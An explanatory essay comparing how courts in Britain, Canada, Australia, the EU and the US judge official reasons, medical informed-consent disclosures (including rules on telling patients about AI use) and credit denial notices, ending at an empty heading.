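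The council argued that the minutes of the meeting made its reasons clear. They recorded the view of three councillors that building fewer homes could make the scheme unviable, and that screening could minimise the damage to the landscape. Lord Carnwath, writing for a unanimous court, doubted that three people's views could stand for the whole committee's, and found serious gaps even if they could:

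- The council's own advisers thought the smaller scheme would be viable, while the developer's consultants calculated that it would give the land a value of minus £3.03 million. The councillors preferred the developer's view without explaining why.
- The officers had warned that landscaping would be "largely ineffective" at hiding the houses. The councillors did not explain why they disagreed.
- The councillors wanted the economic benefits of the hotel, but dropped the officers' plan for making sure that the developer built it.

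The UK Supreme Court asked whether the council had left "genuine doubt" about what it had decided and why, beyond the doubt a lawyer can raise about almost any text. It found genuine doubt and quashed the permission.

If the councillors had followed their officers' advice, they might not have had to write anything, because readers could have taken the officers' report as the councillors' reasons. Even councillors who reject the advice normally need to explain only where they disagree with it. This is a sensible way to keep reasons short, since those disagreements are what is most likely to puzzle a reader.

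In *Oakley*, Lord Justice Sales had worried that a duty to give reasons would deter public-spirited volunteers from serving on councils. Lord Carnwath replied that councillors need rational grounds for their decisions anyway, so the duty only makes them disclose what they should already have. This reply is convincing for a single official but less so for a committee, whose members may vote the same way for different reasons.

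### Arguments that need an answer

Canadian courts pay closer attention to what the affected person argued. The leading case, the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), concerned an official's decision to cancel the citizenship certificate of a man born in Toronto to undercover Russian agents. The judges warned reviewing courts against a "treasure hunt for error" and accepted that officials would be paralysed if they had to answer every argument. But officials must "meaningfully grapple" with the central arguments, or a court may doubt that they were listening.

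The same court applied this strictly in *Mason v. Canada* (2023). Earl Mason, a foreign national, was charged with attempted murder after an argument in a bar, but the case ended because of delay, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* (2023). The immigration authorities then tried to exclude him on "security grounds", under a provision about violence that might endanger people in Canada. Mason argued that the provision covered only violence connected with national security. A tribunal, the Immigration Appeal Division, disagreed, giving reasons that discussed the statute's wording, a dictionary definition and earlier cases.

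The tribunal did not answer some of Mason's main arguments. He had pointed out that the statute gives people excluded on security grounds narrower options for relief than people excluded for crimes. If a court had convicted him, he could have asked to stay on humanitarian grounds, but without a conviction he could only try to satisfy a minister that his presence was not contrary to the national interest. He had also argued that, on the tribunal's reading, a fight in a bar or schoolyard could lead to deportation.

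The Federal Court of Appeal held that the tribunal had dealt with the arguments about the statute "implicitly", and was reassured by the quality of the rest of the tribunal's reasoning. The Supreme Court of Canada saw no sign that the tribunal had considered those arguments. It also held that the Court of Appeal had supplied its own justification when it read the tribunal's decision as covering only violence that came close to threatening life. In *Vavilov*, the Supreme Court had adopted another judge's remark that courts may "connect the dots on the page" where the lines are easy to draw. Like the American rule in *Bowman*, this leaves room for disagreement about which lines are easy to draw.

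Australian law requires fewer replies to opposing views. Eyup Kocak, a tyre builder, injured his neck at work in 1996. His symptoms worsened in 2009 and he claimed compensation, according to the High Court of Australia's summary of the case. A panel of doctors assessed him and formed its own view. Victoria's Court of Appeal found the panel's reasons inadequate, mainly because they did not explain why it rejected other expert medical opinion, according to the University of Melbourne's *Wingfoot Australia Partners Pty Ltd v Kocak* (2013). The High Court reversed that ruling.

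The High Court of Australia's *Wingfoot Australia Partners Pty Ltd v Kocak* (2013) requires a medical panel to set out the actual path of reasoning that led to its opinion, in enough detail for a court to see whether it made a legal error. A plausible justification that played no part in the panel's thinking would not be enough. The panel need not explain why it did not reach somebody else's opinion, because its job is to apply its own medical expertise, not to decide between other experts' opinions.

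A panel can fail this test by contradicting itself. *Slade v John Patrick Pty Ltd* (2014) concerned a woman who had inhaled toxic fumes at a site meeting. The legal bulletin Benchmark (2014) reports that a judge found an unexplained contradiction on the issue the panel had to decide. A panel can also fail by leaving out a step. According to the law firm McCabes, one panel found that an accident had torn cartilage in a claimant's spine but didn't explain why, and a judge ruled for the insurer. In another insurance case, described in Mondaq's *Does the obligation to respond to a clearly articulated argument*, the judge held that the panel did not have to answer the insurer's precise arguments about what had caused an injury. The panel had considered the cause of the claimant's hip problem and shown how it reached its view.

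The difference from Canada may be partly due to the kind of body involved. The tribunal in Mason had to choose between two sides' arguments, whereas the panel in Kocak had to give a medical opinion. An Australian tribunal that hears a dispute might well have to give the parties a fuller answer than a panel of doctors does.

### Higher stakes

The Canadian and British courts appear to disagree about whether a serious decision needs fuller reasons. Under *Vavilov*, reasons "must reflect the stakes" when a decision has severe consequences for someone, such as a threat to life, liberty, dignity or livelihood. Mason faced deportation, so the tribunal's reasons had to show that it took this seriously. The House of Lords thought the Court of Appeal might have been wrong to demand fuller reasons because of the Green Belt's importance.

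The British and Canadian rules differ less than they appear to. If someone stands to lose their home or job, that is usually one of the main issues, and a British decision-maker would have to address it anyway. The two courts were also protecting people in different positions. The inspector's short reasons favoured Mrs Porter, and a higher standard would have helped the council remove her. The Canadian rule concerns harm to the person subject to official power, so it would not have helped the council. A rule that every important decision needs long reasons would be worse than either, because it would make generous decisions as easy to challenge as harsh ones.

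### What the reader already knows

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. The EU's judges have long held that how detailed the reasons must be depends on the circumstances, including the content of the decision, the nature of the reasons, and the interest that the decision's recipients and others directly affected have in an explanation. According to a judgment available on Lexploria, the reasons need not cover every relevant fact and point of law, and judges consider their context as well as their wording.

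The leading case on complaints is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Chambre syndicale nationale* (1998), known as *Sytraval*. French firms that transported cash complained that France was unlawfully subsidising a competitor owned by the post office. The European Commission, which polices such subsidies, rejected the complaint. The court held that the Commission had to explain why the facts and legal points in the complaint did not prove a subsidy, but could ignore points that were plainly irrelevant or secondary. It upheld the annulment of the Commission's decision because the Commission had not given adequate reasons.

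Reasons can be shorter when the recipient already knows the background. A firm that has corresponded with the Commission for a year may understand a short decision that an outsider would not. British judges likewise read a planning decision letter as addressed to people who know the dispute. The Supreme Court of Canada also reads reasons together with the file, but it does not let an authority make up for inadequate reasons by relying on internal records that the affected person could not see.

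*Sytraval* also distinguishes whether reasons are adequate from whether they are correct. Ms Hale, for instance, would do better to challenge the finding that she had a partner than to challenge the adequacy of the explanation in her letter.

### Two refusals of the same licence

Suppose Ms Demir applies for a licence to sell hot food from a van in Mill Lane until 1 am. The council's policy rules out trading that would unduly disturb residents, and several residents object to the noise. She replies that she has replaced her generator with a silent battery, and that people leaving the pubs keep the street noisy anyway. The council could refuse her with a specific letter:

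> We refuse your application to trade in Mill Lane until 1 am because your customers would unduly disturb residents. We accept that your van would be quiet, but we are concerned about people queuing and talking beneath bedroom windows. You told us that the pubs make the street noisy anyway, but our officer's sound readings on three Saturdays show that it is quiet by midnight. You could apply to trade until 11 pm, or to use Station Square, where nobody lives.

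Or it could send a boilerplate letter:

> We have carefully considered your application, the objections, your response to them and our street trading policy. Under the policy, we may refuse a licence if trading would unduly disturb residents. You say that your van would not do so, and residents say that it would. Having taken all relevant matters into account, we are satisfied that the proposed trading would unduly disturb residents. We have therefore decided to refuse your application.

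The letters are nearly the same length, but an official or a piece of software could send the boilerplate one to almost any late-night trader without reading the application. Courts developed the four tests for other kinds of decision, but each gives a fairly clear result here.

| Test | Specific letter | Boilerplate letter |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Adequate: it settles both disputed points and helps her decide what to apply for next | Inadequate: it leaves genuine doubt about what the council made of the battery and the pubs |
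| Canada | Adequate: it answers both of her central arguments | Inadequate: it repeats the policy, summarises the arguments and announces a result |
| Australia | Adequate: a court can follow the steps from the queues and sound readings to the refusal | Inadequate: it contains a conclusion but no path to it |
| European Union | Adequate: she and a court can both see the ground of refusal | Inadequate, unless she already knew the details |

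If the specific letter did not mention the pubs, it might still pass in Australia, because it would still show how the council reasoned from queues to disturbance. It would probably fail in Canada, because the pubs were one of her two central arguments, and in Britain, because the noise at midnight was a disputed fact central to the case.

If Ms Demir had told the council that late trading brought in most of her income, a Canadian court would expect the letter to deal with her livelihood. A British court would expect this only if her livelihood was a main issue, which it might not be under a policy concerned with residents' sleep.

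If an officer had sent her the sound readings a week earlier and explained the worry about queues, the boilerplate letter might be enough under EU law, and perhaps in Britain too, because she would know what it meant.

### Whether the recipient must show harm

The four systems disagree most clearly about what happens when inadequate reasons have not harmed the challenger. Under British planning law, the challenge fails. In *Save Britain's Heritage* (1991), Lord Bridge described three usual kinds of harm: the reasons may leave a substantial doubt about whether the decision was lawful, a refused applicant may be unable to judge the prospects of a different application, or an opponent may be unable to tell how the decision will affect later decisions. Ms Demir could easily show harm if this rule applied to her, since she cannot tell from the boilerplate letter whether 11 pm would be acceptable.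 She would find it much harder if she had already sold the van and left the trade.

Lord Bridge treated adequacy and harm as a single question. In *Dover*, Lord Carnwath doubted that this was helpful, because a court has to know what is missing from the reasons before it can tell what harm the gap did. The requirement to prove harm comes from the statute on challenges to planning decisions by ministers and inspectors. It did not apply in *Dover*, which was an ordinary judicial review of a council's decision. Judges in such cases can still decline to quash a decision if the defect did no substantial harm.

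In Canada, someone challenging a public decision has to show that the reasons have a serious flaw, but not that the flaw caused separate harm. The flaw's consequences matter later, when the court chooses a remedy. The court normally sends the case back to the decision-maker, but does not have to if only one outcome is possible. In Mr Vavilov's case, the court annulled the official's decision and saw no point in sending the case back, so he kept his citizenship.

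Mondaq's *Everything happens for a reason* explains that the effect of inadequate reasons in Australia depends on the statute that requires them. If a medical panel like Mr Kocak's gives inadequate reasons, that is itself a legal error, and a court can quash the panel's opinion. But Mr Kocak faced another obstacle. The panel's opinion no longer had any legal effect, so the court had nothing to quash.

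EU law is the strictest on decision-makers. Under *Sytraval*, inadequate reasons breach an essential procedural requirement, and judges must raise this even if the challenger has not.

The British planning rule has a good purpose. Lord Bridge feared that challenges would come to test officials' "skill in draftsmanship" instead of their reasoning, and Mrs Porter could have lost her home over a drafting point. Lord Bridge's three kinds of harm include not knowing the reasons, which largely answers the objection that someone who hasn't been told the reasons is badly placed to prove what she would have done with them. The rule then mainly excludes challenges by people who already know the reasons or no longer have any use for them. Whether it should exclude those challenges too depends on whom the reasons are for. If they are also for courts and the public, as EU law assumes, a bad explanation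 can do damage even when its recipient has lost nothing.

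## What a patient must be told before consenting

The decision about treatment belongs to the patient, so courts ask whether the patient learned enough to make it. A doctor can fail this test even if their medical reasoning was sound.

### From medical custom to material information

For much of the twentieth century, courts let the medical profession set the standard. Under the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 English case, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what the doctor did as proper, even if other doctors would have acted differently. The test suits diagnosis and treatment, where competent doctors often disagree. In *Sidaway* (1985), most of the House of Lords also applied it, with qualifications, to what a doctor must tell a patient. Most American courts likewise asked what doctors in the community customarily disclosed.

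The newer test is based on what matters to the patient. In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to consider it significant when deciding whether to have the treatment. In *Rogers v. Whitaker* (1992), the High Court of Australia added that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would be likely to consider it significant. The UK Supreme Court adopted both parts in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), so British doctors must now take reasonable care to make patients aware of the material risks of the treatment they recommend, and of any reasonable alternatives.

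The D.C. Circuit refused to limit disclosure to risks that would each make a patient decline treatment by itself. It reasoned that other risks can still be significant, because a patient might accept either of two risks alone but not both together.

The judges criticized the older test for several reasons. The D.C. Circuit doubted that doctors had a custom about disclosure, and suspected that witnesses who described one were giving their own opinions. The High Court of Australia noted that under *Bolam*, a patient's questions about a risk should make no difference, since medical opinion determines what the doctor must say. The UK Supreme Court added that doctors who disclose different amounts often disagree about how much respect they owe patients rather than about medicine.

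Courts still need doctors to testify about what the risks are and how often they occur. But the Supreme Court of California wrote in *Cobbs v. Grant* (1972) that once the patient knows these risks, weighing them against personal hopes and fears "is not an expert skill".

The UK Supreme Court listed the drawbacks of this change: some patients would rather trust their doctor, consultations are short, and doctors may practise defensively and face more lawsuits with less predictable results. But it noted that patients may decline to hear about risks, and that professional guidance had long recommended similar discussions. It accepted that results would be less predictable and considered this tolerable.

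### Why no percentage settles materiality

Jerry Canterbury was a 19-year-old FBI typist with severe back pain. In 1959 a neurosurgeon, Dr Spence, removed part of a vertebra without telling him that about 1% of such operations lead to paralysis. When Canterbury's mother asked if the operation was serious, Spence said it was no more so than any other. Canterbury fell from his hospital bed the next day, and within hours he could not move his legs. Years later he still needed crutches. Spence testified that mentioning the risk might have deterred patients from surgery they needed. The D.C. Circuit held that a jury should decide whether he should have disclosed the risk.

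Maree Whitaker had been almost blind in her right eye since the age of nine. In 1984 Dr Rogers, an eye surgeon, advised an operation that would improve the eye's appearance and probably restore some sight. He did not warn her about sympathetic ophthalmia, a condition in which surgery on one eye causes inflammation that damages the other. It occurred about once in 14,000 such operations, perhaps slightly more often after an old injury like hers. She developed it and lost the sight in her good eye.

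She had questioned Rogers "incessantly" about complications and asked for something to cover the good eye during the operation. But she never asked whether surgery on one eye could harm the other, and some doctors testified that they would have mentioned the condition only if asked exactly that. The High Court of Australia found this view "curious". Her anxiety about the eye was obvious, so Rogers should have warned her.

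Nadine Montgomery was just over five feet tall and had diabetes, which tends to produce large babies with broad shoulders. There was a 9–10% chance that her baby's shoulders would stick during a vaginal birth, which is called *shoulder dystocia*. The UK Supreme Court put the risk of severe harm to the baby much lower, at about 1 in 500 for damage to the nerves of the arm and below 1 in 1,000 for brain damage or death from lack of oxygen. Her obstetrician, Dr McLellan, did not mention shoulder dystocia, although Mrs Montgomery had said she was worried about the baby's size. When her son was born in 1999, his shoulders stuck for twelve minutes, leaving him with cerebral palsy and a paralysed arm.

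The Scottish courts had rejected her claim because they focused on the small risk of grave injury. The UK Supreme Court focused instead on the 9–10% risk of shoulder dystocia, which is itself an emergency and can require doctors to push the baby back into the womb or cut through the mother's pelvic joint. The risks of a planned caesarean were tiny by comparison. McLellan had also testified that she didn't mention the risk because women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean, which is very strong evidence that the risk was material.

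The table sets these three risks beside five from older American cases that the D.C. Circuit cited.

| Risk that the doctor did not disclose | Odds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder dystocia | 9–10% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Death, paralysis or other injury | 3% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Loss of an eye | 1.5% | Doctor not liable |
| Loss of hearing | 1% | Doctor should have disclosed it |
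| Paralysis after back surgery | About 1% | A jury had to decide |
| Perforated oesophagus | 1 in 250 to 1 in 500 | Doctor not liable |
| Loss of sight in the only good eye | About 1 in 14,000 | Doctor should have disclosed it |
| Aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow | 1 in 800,000 | Doctor not liable |

The courts did not all apply the same test, so the table makes the law look a little more erratic than it is. Still, no cut-off fits these results. A rule requiring disclosure only of risks above 1% would have left Whitaker without a claim, and a cut-off low enough to cover her would require doctors to disclose a great many remote complications.

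The UK Supreme Court explained that a risk's significance also depends on how the harm would affect the patient's life, how much the patient stands to gain from treatment, and the alternatives and their risks. Whitaker risked total blindness from an optional operation. The same odds might matter little to someone who needed urgent surgery to save an eye.

Another difficulty with percentages is that they depend on which harm is counted. In *Montgomery*, the same birth carried a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, but only a small fraction of a 1% risk of brain damage. A doctor who wanted to stay under a threshold could often do so by describing the danger more narrowly.

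### Where the duty stops

None of these courts requires doctors to disclose everything. The D.C. Circuit declined to require "full" disclosure, and thought that patients need no warning about dangers they already know of or that most people would expect, such as infection after surgery.

In *Cobbs*, a surgeon operated on a man's duodenal ulcer without discussing the risks. The patient lost his spleen, which is injured in about 5% of such operations, then developed a new ulcer and lost half his stomach. The Supreme Court of California held that a surgeon must disclose any known risk of death or serious harm in a complicated procedure and explain possible complications in plain words. But the court said "a mini-course in medical science is not required", and doctors need not discuss the remote dangers of common procedures. It noted that an ordinary blood test can lead to abscesses, blood poisoning,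 a clot in the lung and death. Listing these before every blood test would frighten patients without helping them decide.

The court also left a small role for medical custom. Beyond the serious risks, a doctor must disclose whatever else a skilled practitioner would disclose in the circumstances. This requirement became important in the Supreme Court of California's *Arato v. Avedon* (1993).

Miklos Arato, a 42-year-old electrical contractor, had pancreatic cancer, which only 5–10% of patients survived for five years. He had ticked a box on a form saying he wanted to be told the truth about his condition. His doctors told him that most people with the disease die of it and that a recurrence would be incurable, but gave him no survival figures. He went through chemotherapy and radiation and died about a year after his diagnosis. His family said that if he had known the figures, he would have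 refused treatment, spent his last months at home and put his business in order.

The jury found that the doctors had disclosed enough, and the Supreme Court of California declined to require doctors to disclose survival statistics because it thought patients and their circumstances vary too much for a fixed list of disclosures. Survival figures are not a risk of the treatment, so the court classed them as "additional information", which doctors must disclose only when professional practice calls for it. It also held that doctors need not protect a patient's business interests, though they must disclose their own financial interests that may affect their medical judgment.

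The court also argued that figures for a whole population are a poor guide to what will happen to one patient. But that argument would also count against disclosing the 1% risk of paralysis in *Canterbury*, which was a population figure too. The result is easier to defend on the facts. Arato already knew that his cancer was usually fatal, and he continued treatment after reading a newspaper report that only 1% of men with the disease lived for five years.

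Two exceptions excuse a doctor from disclosing even material risks. In an emergency, the doctor may treat an unconscious patient who would otherwise suffer serious harm, though the D.C. Circuit expects an attempt to reach a relative if there is time. A doctor may also withhold information that would seriously damage the patient's health, for example by making the patient too distressed to decide rationally.

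Bad news upsets most people, so the exception for serious harm could easily cover most cases. Courts therefore do not let doctors rely on it merely because the patient might refuse the treatment the doctor thinks best. McLellan could not use it, because she worried that women would choose caesareans. In *Rogers*, Justice Gaudron would have narrowed it further, to emergencies and patients who cannot take in or properly weigh the information.

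### Ten possible treatments

A patient also needs to know about alternatives, but the UK Supreme Court has left doctors much of the choice about which ones to mention. According to the court's summary of his case, Neil McCulloch, 39, went into hospital with chest pains in 2012. Dr Labinjoh, a cardiologist, considered pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, but the signs were unclear. When she saw him during his second stay, he told her he had no pain, and she did not suggest anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen. He went home and died of a cardiac arrest the next day. Some doctors would have prescribed the drugs, while other responsible doctors agreed with her. His family argued that she should at least have told him about the drugs.

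The UK Supreme Court's *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023) unanimously rejected the claim. The judges held that the *Bolam* test decides which alternatives are reasonable, and they explained the rule with an example:

1. A doctor makes a diagnosis for which there are ten possible treatments. For each of the ten, some responsible body of medical opinion would regard it as an option.
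2. Using clinical judgment, the doctor concludes that only four are reasonable for this patient, and a responsible body of opinion supports that conclusion.
3. The doctor must tell the patient about all four, including the three that the doctor does not recommend, and about having no treatment if that is reasonable too.
4. For each of these options, the doctor must explain the advantages, disadvantages and material risks.
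5. The doctor need not mention the other six.

Medical opinion therefore controls steps 1 and 2, and the patient's needs control step 4. The doctor can't list only a preferred treatment, because the duty covers every option the doctor judges reasonable. But suppose a second doctor, with equally respectable support, thinks treatments three to eight are the reasonable ones. Two patients with the same illness would then hear different lists, and neither would learn that the other list exists.

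The UK Supreme Court gave several reasons for accepting this. Choosing suitable treatments, like identifying risks, is a matter of medical skill. Doctors should not have to present options they consider unsuitable. Patients might struggle to choose a treatment if doctors had to describe every possible one. Doctors also could not predict which treatments a judge would later call reasonable.

*Disappointingly clinical*, a journal article on the case, argues that the ruling is inconsistent with *Montgomery* and could undo much of its progress. The criticism is persuasive where responsible doctors disagree about a treatment. The judges borrowed an example of a common drug that would be dangerous for a patient already taking another one, and nobody would want a doctor to offer that. But some of Labinjoh's colleagues would have prescribed ibuprofen, and a sentence telling McCulloch so is unlikely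 to have overwhelmed him. The ruling is more persuasive about the doctor's role, because a patient who chooses from a doctor's list will reasonably assume that the doctor thinks each option suitable.

### Would the patient have chosen differently?

A doctor who fails to disclose a material risk owes compensation only if that risk then injures the patient. In most courts, the patient must also show that disclosure would have changed the decision. In *Duce* (2018), an English case that the UK Supreme Court discusses, a woman suffered permanent nerve pain after a hysterectomy. She lost partly because the evidence showed that she would have had the operation even if warned.

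The objection to relying on the patient's testimony is that it is given in hindsight. By the time of the trial the patient has suffered the injury, and almost anyone in that position would sincerely say that a warning would have made them refuse. The D.C. Circuit thought such testimony little better than a guess. It asked instead what a prudent person in the patient's position would have decided with adequate information, and California adopted the same test. The patient may still testify, but the answer does not depend on whether the jury believes the testimony.

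This rule protects doctors from claims made in hindsight, but it disadvantages unusual patients. The same judges had written that patients may refuse treatment for any reason that appeals to them. Yet someone with a particular dread of paralysis, who would have refused a sensible operation, receives no compensation if a prudent person would have accepted it.

*Montgomery* suggests a better reply to the objection, which is to look for evidence that the injury could not have influenced. The trial judge had distrusted Mrs Montgomery's account because of hindsight. The UK Supreme Court relied instead on the worries she had expressed while pregnant, and on McLellan's own testimony that she would no doubt have asked for a caesarean. Such evidence won't always exist. AORN's *Inspiration of Informed Consent Dead at 78* reports that Canterbury lost at his second trial, where jurors doubted his claim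 partly because he had agreed to another operation after the first left him partly paralysed.

The House of Lords made an exception to the usual rule in *Chester v Afshar* (2004). A surgeon did not warn Miss Chester of a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage from spinal surgery. He operated competently, but the damage occurred. She did not claim that she would never have had the operation. The trial judge found only that she would have taken further advice and not had it that day.

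She won by three votes to two. In one sense the missing warning did cause her injury, because at odds of 1–2% an operation on another day would very probably have gone well. But the warning would not have made the operation any safer. Lord Hoffmann, dissenting, compared her to someone who complains that nobody told her the odds at roulette, even though, if told, she would just have played the following week. The majority accepted that her case did not fit ordinary principles of causation, but allowed the claim because the duty to warn would otherwise be useless to patients who need time to think, who are among those it most obviously serves.

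Hoffmann's argument about causation seems right. Chester lost the chance to make up her own mind, and a modest payment for that loss would have matched the wrong better than full compensation for the injury.

### Putting the key information first

Fear of leaving something out can make consent documents very long. In medical research, volunteers often receive forms of twenty pages or more. The Common Rule, which governs most research on people funded by US federal agencies, addresses this problem. Since January 2019, it has required consent forms to begin with a "concise and focused presentation of the key information" most likely to help someone understand why they might or might not want to take part.

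In the explanation they published with the revised rule in 2017, the agencies complained that forms had become too long and complex, and seemed designed to protect institutions from lawsuits more than to inform volunteers. As with an overlong refusal letter, readers can miss the point that matters most to them. The agencies suggested that the opening would usually cover five matters:

- that this is research and taking part is voluntary;
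- the study's purpose, length and procedures;
- the foreseeable risks and discomforts;
- the likely benefits to the volunteer or others;
- the alternatives, including other treatments.

The rest of the form must still be detailed enough and may not merely list isolated facts. The rule therefore handles overload by reordering the information, whereas *McCulloch* lets doctors leave some of it out. Reordering is safer for readers because they can still look up what the author thought unimportant, but it gives a lot of power to whoever writes the first page, since many people will read no further.

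### What patients understand

Courts judge doctors more on what they said than on what the patient understood. The D.C. Circuit held that a doctor who makes a reasonable effort to convey enough information has met the duty, even if the patient doesn't fully understand it. The UK Supreme Court went somewhat further, holding that the information must be comprehensible and that neither a large amount of technical detail nor a signed form is enough.

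Patients often understand less than these rules assume. Falagas and colleagues reviewed the research on surgery and clinical trials in *Informed consent: how much and what do patients understand?* (2009). Patients showed adequate overall understanding in only 6 of 21 studies of surgery, and adequate understanding of the risks in 5 of 14. Researchers define "adequate" differently, and some test patients weeks later, which measures memory as well as understanding.

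Tam and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of volunteers in clinical trials. About 76% understood that they could withdraw at any time, but only 52% understood that chance would decide which treatment they received, and 55% could name at least one risk. These volunteers had usually been through a more formal consent process than most patients get.

Patients also tend to err in favour of treatment. In a 2015 review by Hoffmann and Del Mar, most patients overestimated the benefit of a treatment, test or screening programme for 22 of the 34 outcomes with usable data, and most underestimated the harm for 10 of 15. A doctor who says nothing may therefore leave a patient with an overly optimistic view of the treatment.

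*Decision aids* are leaflets, videos or websites that describe each option's benefits and harms, often with numbers, and help people work out which outcomes matter most to them. Stacey and colleagues (2024) reviewed 209 trials with more than 100,000 participants for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Compared with usual care, the aids raised knowledge test scores by about 12 points out of 100. People who used them were nearly twice as likely to judge the risks accurately and about 75% more likely to choose an option that matched their values. Using an aid during a consultation added only about a minute and a half, which weakens the complaint that doctors have no time for proper disclosure.

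It is less clear how often better information changes people's choices. In the 2017 edition of the same review, people who used decision aids were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, but the result was borderline statistically significant. Even if the effect is real, most patients would have made the same choice with better information, so their claims would fail on causation however badly the doctor had informed them.

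### Telling patients about AI

Doctors now use AI to read scans, suggest diagnoses, write up notes and draft messages to patients. Whether they must tell patients depends largely on where they work and what the AI does. In *Informed Consent and Medical AI* (2020), the law professor Glenn Cohen concluded that existing American consent law would generally not make doctors liable for failing to mention that AI had helped them form a recommendation. Some American states have made their own disclosure rules without waiting for courts to decide how well the test of materiality fits AI.

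Texas has gone furthest. Since September 2025, its Senate Bill 1188 has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell their patients that they use it. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers AI used in any health service or treatment and requires the provider to tell the patient about it by the date of the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

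California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, is narrower. Clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must label the message as AI-generated and explain how to reach a person. No label is needed if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. An Illinois law of August 2025 requires therapists to tell clients in writing and obtain their consent before using AI to help record or transcribe a session.

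Professional guidance leaves more to judgment. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI advised hospitals to notify patients when AI directly affects their care, and to seek consent where appropriate. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (Mello, Char and Xu, 2025) proposed that hospitals consider how likely a tool is to cause harm and whether patients could do anything with the information. For example, patients can ask a doctor to switch off an AI tool that transcribes the appointment, but they can do very little about one that helped to set the order of the X-ray queue.

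In a survey of about 2,000 American adults by Platt and colleagues (2024), about 63% said it was "very true" that being notified about AI in their care was important to them. Being told may make patients slightly less satisfied, though. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found that patients on average preferred AI-drafted replies to medical questions, but were less satisfied, by roughly 0.1 points on a five-point scale, when told that AI was the author. This drop probably doesn't justify a hospital's silence, since McLellan's fear of how patients would react did not excuse hers.

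The Texas laws require doctors to disclose that they use AI, but not how often it errs or whether the patient can refuse it. A patient who reads only that "AI may be used in your care" has no information about risks or alternatives. California's label applies to far fewer cases, but it includes instructions for reaching a person.

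## The principal reasons in a credit denial notice

A US lender that refuses someone a loan must tell them what counted against them. Unlike an agency, the lender does not have to show that its reasons were good. But because it is explaining a decision it has already made, a court can compare the explanation with what actually happened.

### The Act, the rule and the interpretation

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to prohibit discrimination in lending, and added the duty to give reasons in 1976. Under OpenJurist's text of *15 USC 1691*, a lender has thirty days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. Anyone it turns down has a right to a statement of reasons. The lender can send the reasons with the refusal, or tell the applicant that they have sixty days to ask for them. Either way, the statement must contain the "specific reasons"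 for the refusal.

Regulation B adds detail to the Act. The Federal Reserve Board originally wrote it, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is now responsible for it. Section 1002.9 requires a lender's reasons to be specific and to indicate the principal ones. Most of the practical guidance is in the official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which has four main points:

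- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may name only factors that the system scored, and may not leave out any principal reason.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.
- The lender need not say how or why a factor counted. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

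Credit law requires lenders to state the reasons that actually led to a denial. If the age of the applicant's car lowered the score, the lender must list "age of automobile" in the notice, even if the applicant can't see what an old car has to do with repaying a loan. The notice does not have to justify using that factor.

Many lenders combine a score with an employee's judgment. The reasons must then come from the stage that the applicant failed. If an application passes the scoring stage but an employee refuses it, the notice must give the factors that the employee reviewed. If the score is neither high enough to approve nor low enough to refuse, and an employee then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. A lender that handled a loan application as the council handled Ms Hale's claim would probably have to name her frequent moves as well as the supposed partner.

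Some lenders automatically refuse anyone with a particular negative item on their record, such as a bankruptcy, and must then name that item in the notice. A lender cannot give an incomplete application as the reason if it had enough information to decide and did so.

### Why "insufficient" is not enough

Regulation B, as BankersOnline reproduces it, expressly bars a lender from explaining a denial simply by citing its "internal standards or policies" or by writing that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Both statements may be true, but they apply to nearly everyone the lender refuses, so the applicant learns little from them beyond the fact of the refusal. The boilerplate letter to Ms Demir had the same fault.

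The leading case is *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Louisiana, Mississippi and Texas. Terry Fischl was 27 and earned about $4,000 a month from two sales jobs. In 1980 he applied to borrow $12,000 towards a $15,000 BMW. The lender, GMAC, obtained a credit report that wrongly listed one of his current jobs as a past one and a Sears account in good standing as a mere inquiry. GMAC's credit supervisor decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and that he had never kept up monthly payments as large as those for the BMW. The refusal letter said only that "credit references are insufficient".

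The trial judge ruled for GMAC because its stated reason closely resembled "insufficient credit references", a reason on the Federal Reserve Board's sample form. The appeals court reversed. Its first argument was that the Board's phrase suggests too few references, while GMAC's suggests that something is wrong with them. Few people who had just been refused a car loan would notice this distinction.

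The court's other argument is much better. Even if the phrases meant the same thing, GMAC's phrase did not tell Fischl that his credit history was short or that the loan was large compared with his existing debts. A GMAC employee admitted at the trial that the phrase could cover "many things". Fischl could not use the letter to improve his application, correct his record or guard against discrimination. GMAC's staff told him more when he telephoned, but the court held that this did not make up for the letter's inadequacy.

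The judges also relied on the Board's warning that lenders using its form should not just tick the closest box. For instance, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references".

*Fischl* is in slight tension with the rule that lenders need not say how or why a factor counted. The court quoted a commentator's complaint that "insufficient" leaves applicants to guess what would be sufficient. But the interpretation allows reasons like "length of credit history", which leave them guessing too. The decision and the rule are compatible if a lender must identify the factor it actually used but need not explain it.

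This leaves room for argument about how narrowly to define a factor. In the Missouri case *Higgins v. JC Penney, Inc* (1986), an applicant complained that "type of credit reference" did not tell her that she had scored poorly because she lacked a major bank card or a gas card. The judge accepted that *Fischl* supported her. But if the store scored the type of reference as a single factor, the phrase accurately named that factor.

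### One scorecard, two sets of reasons

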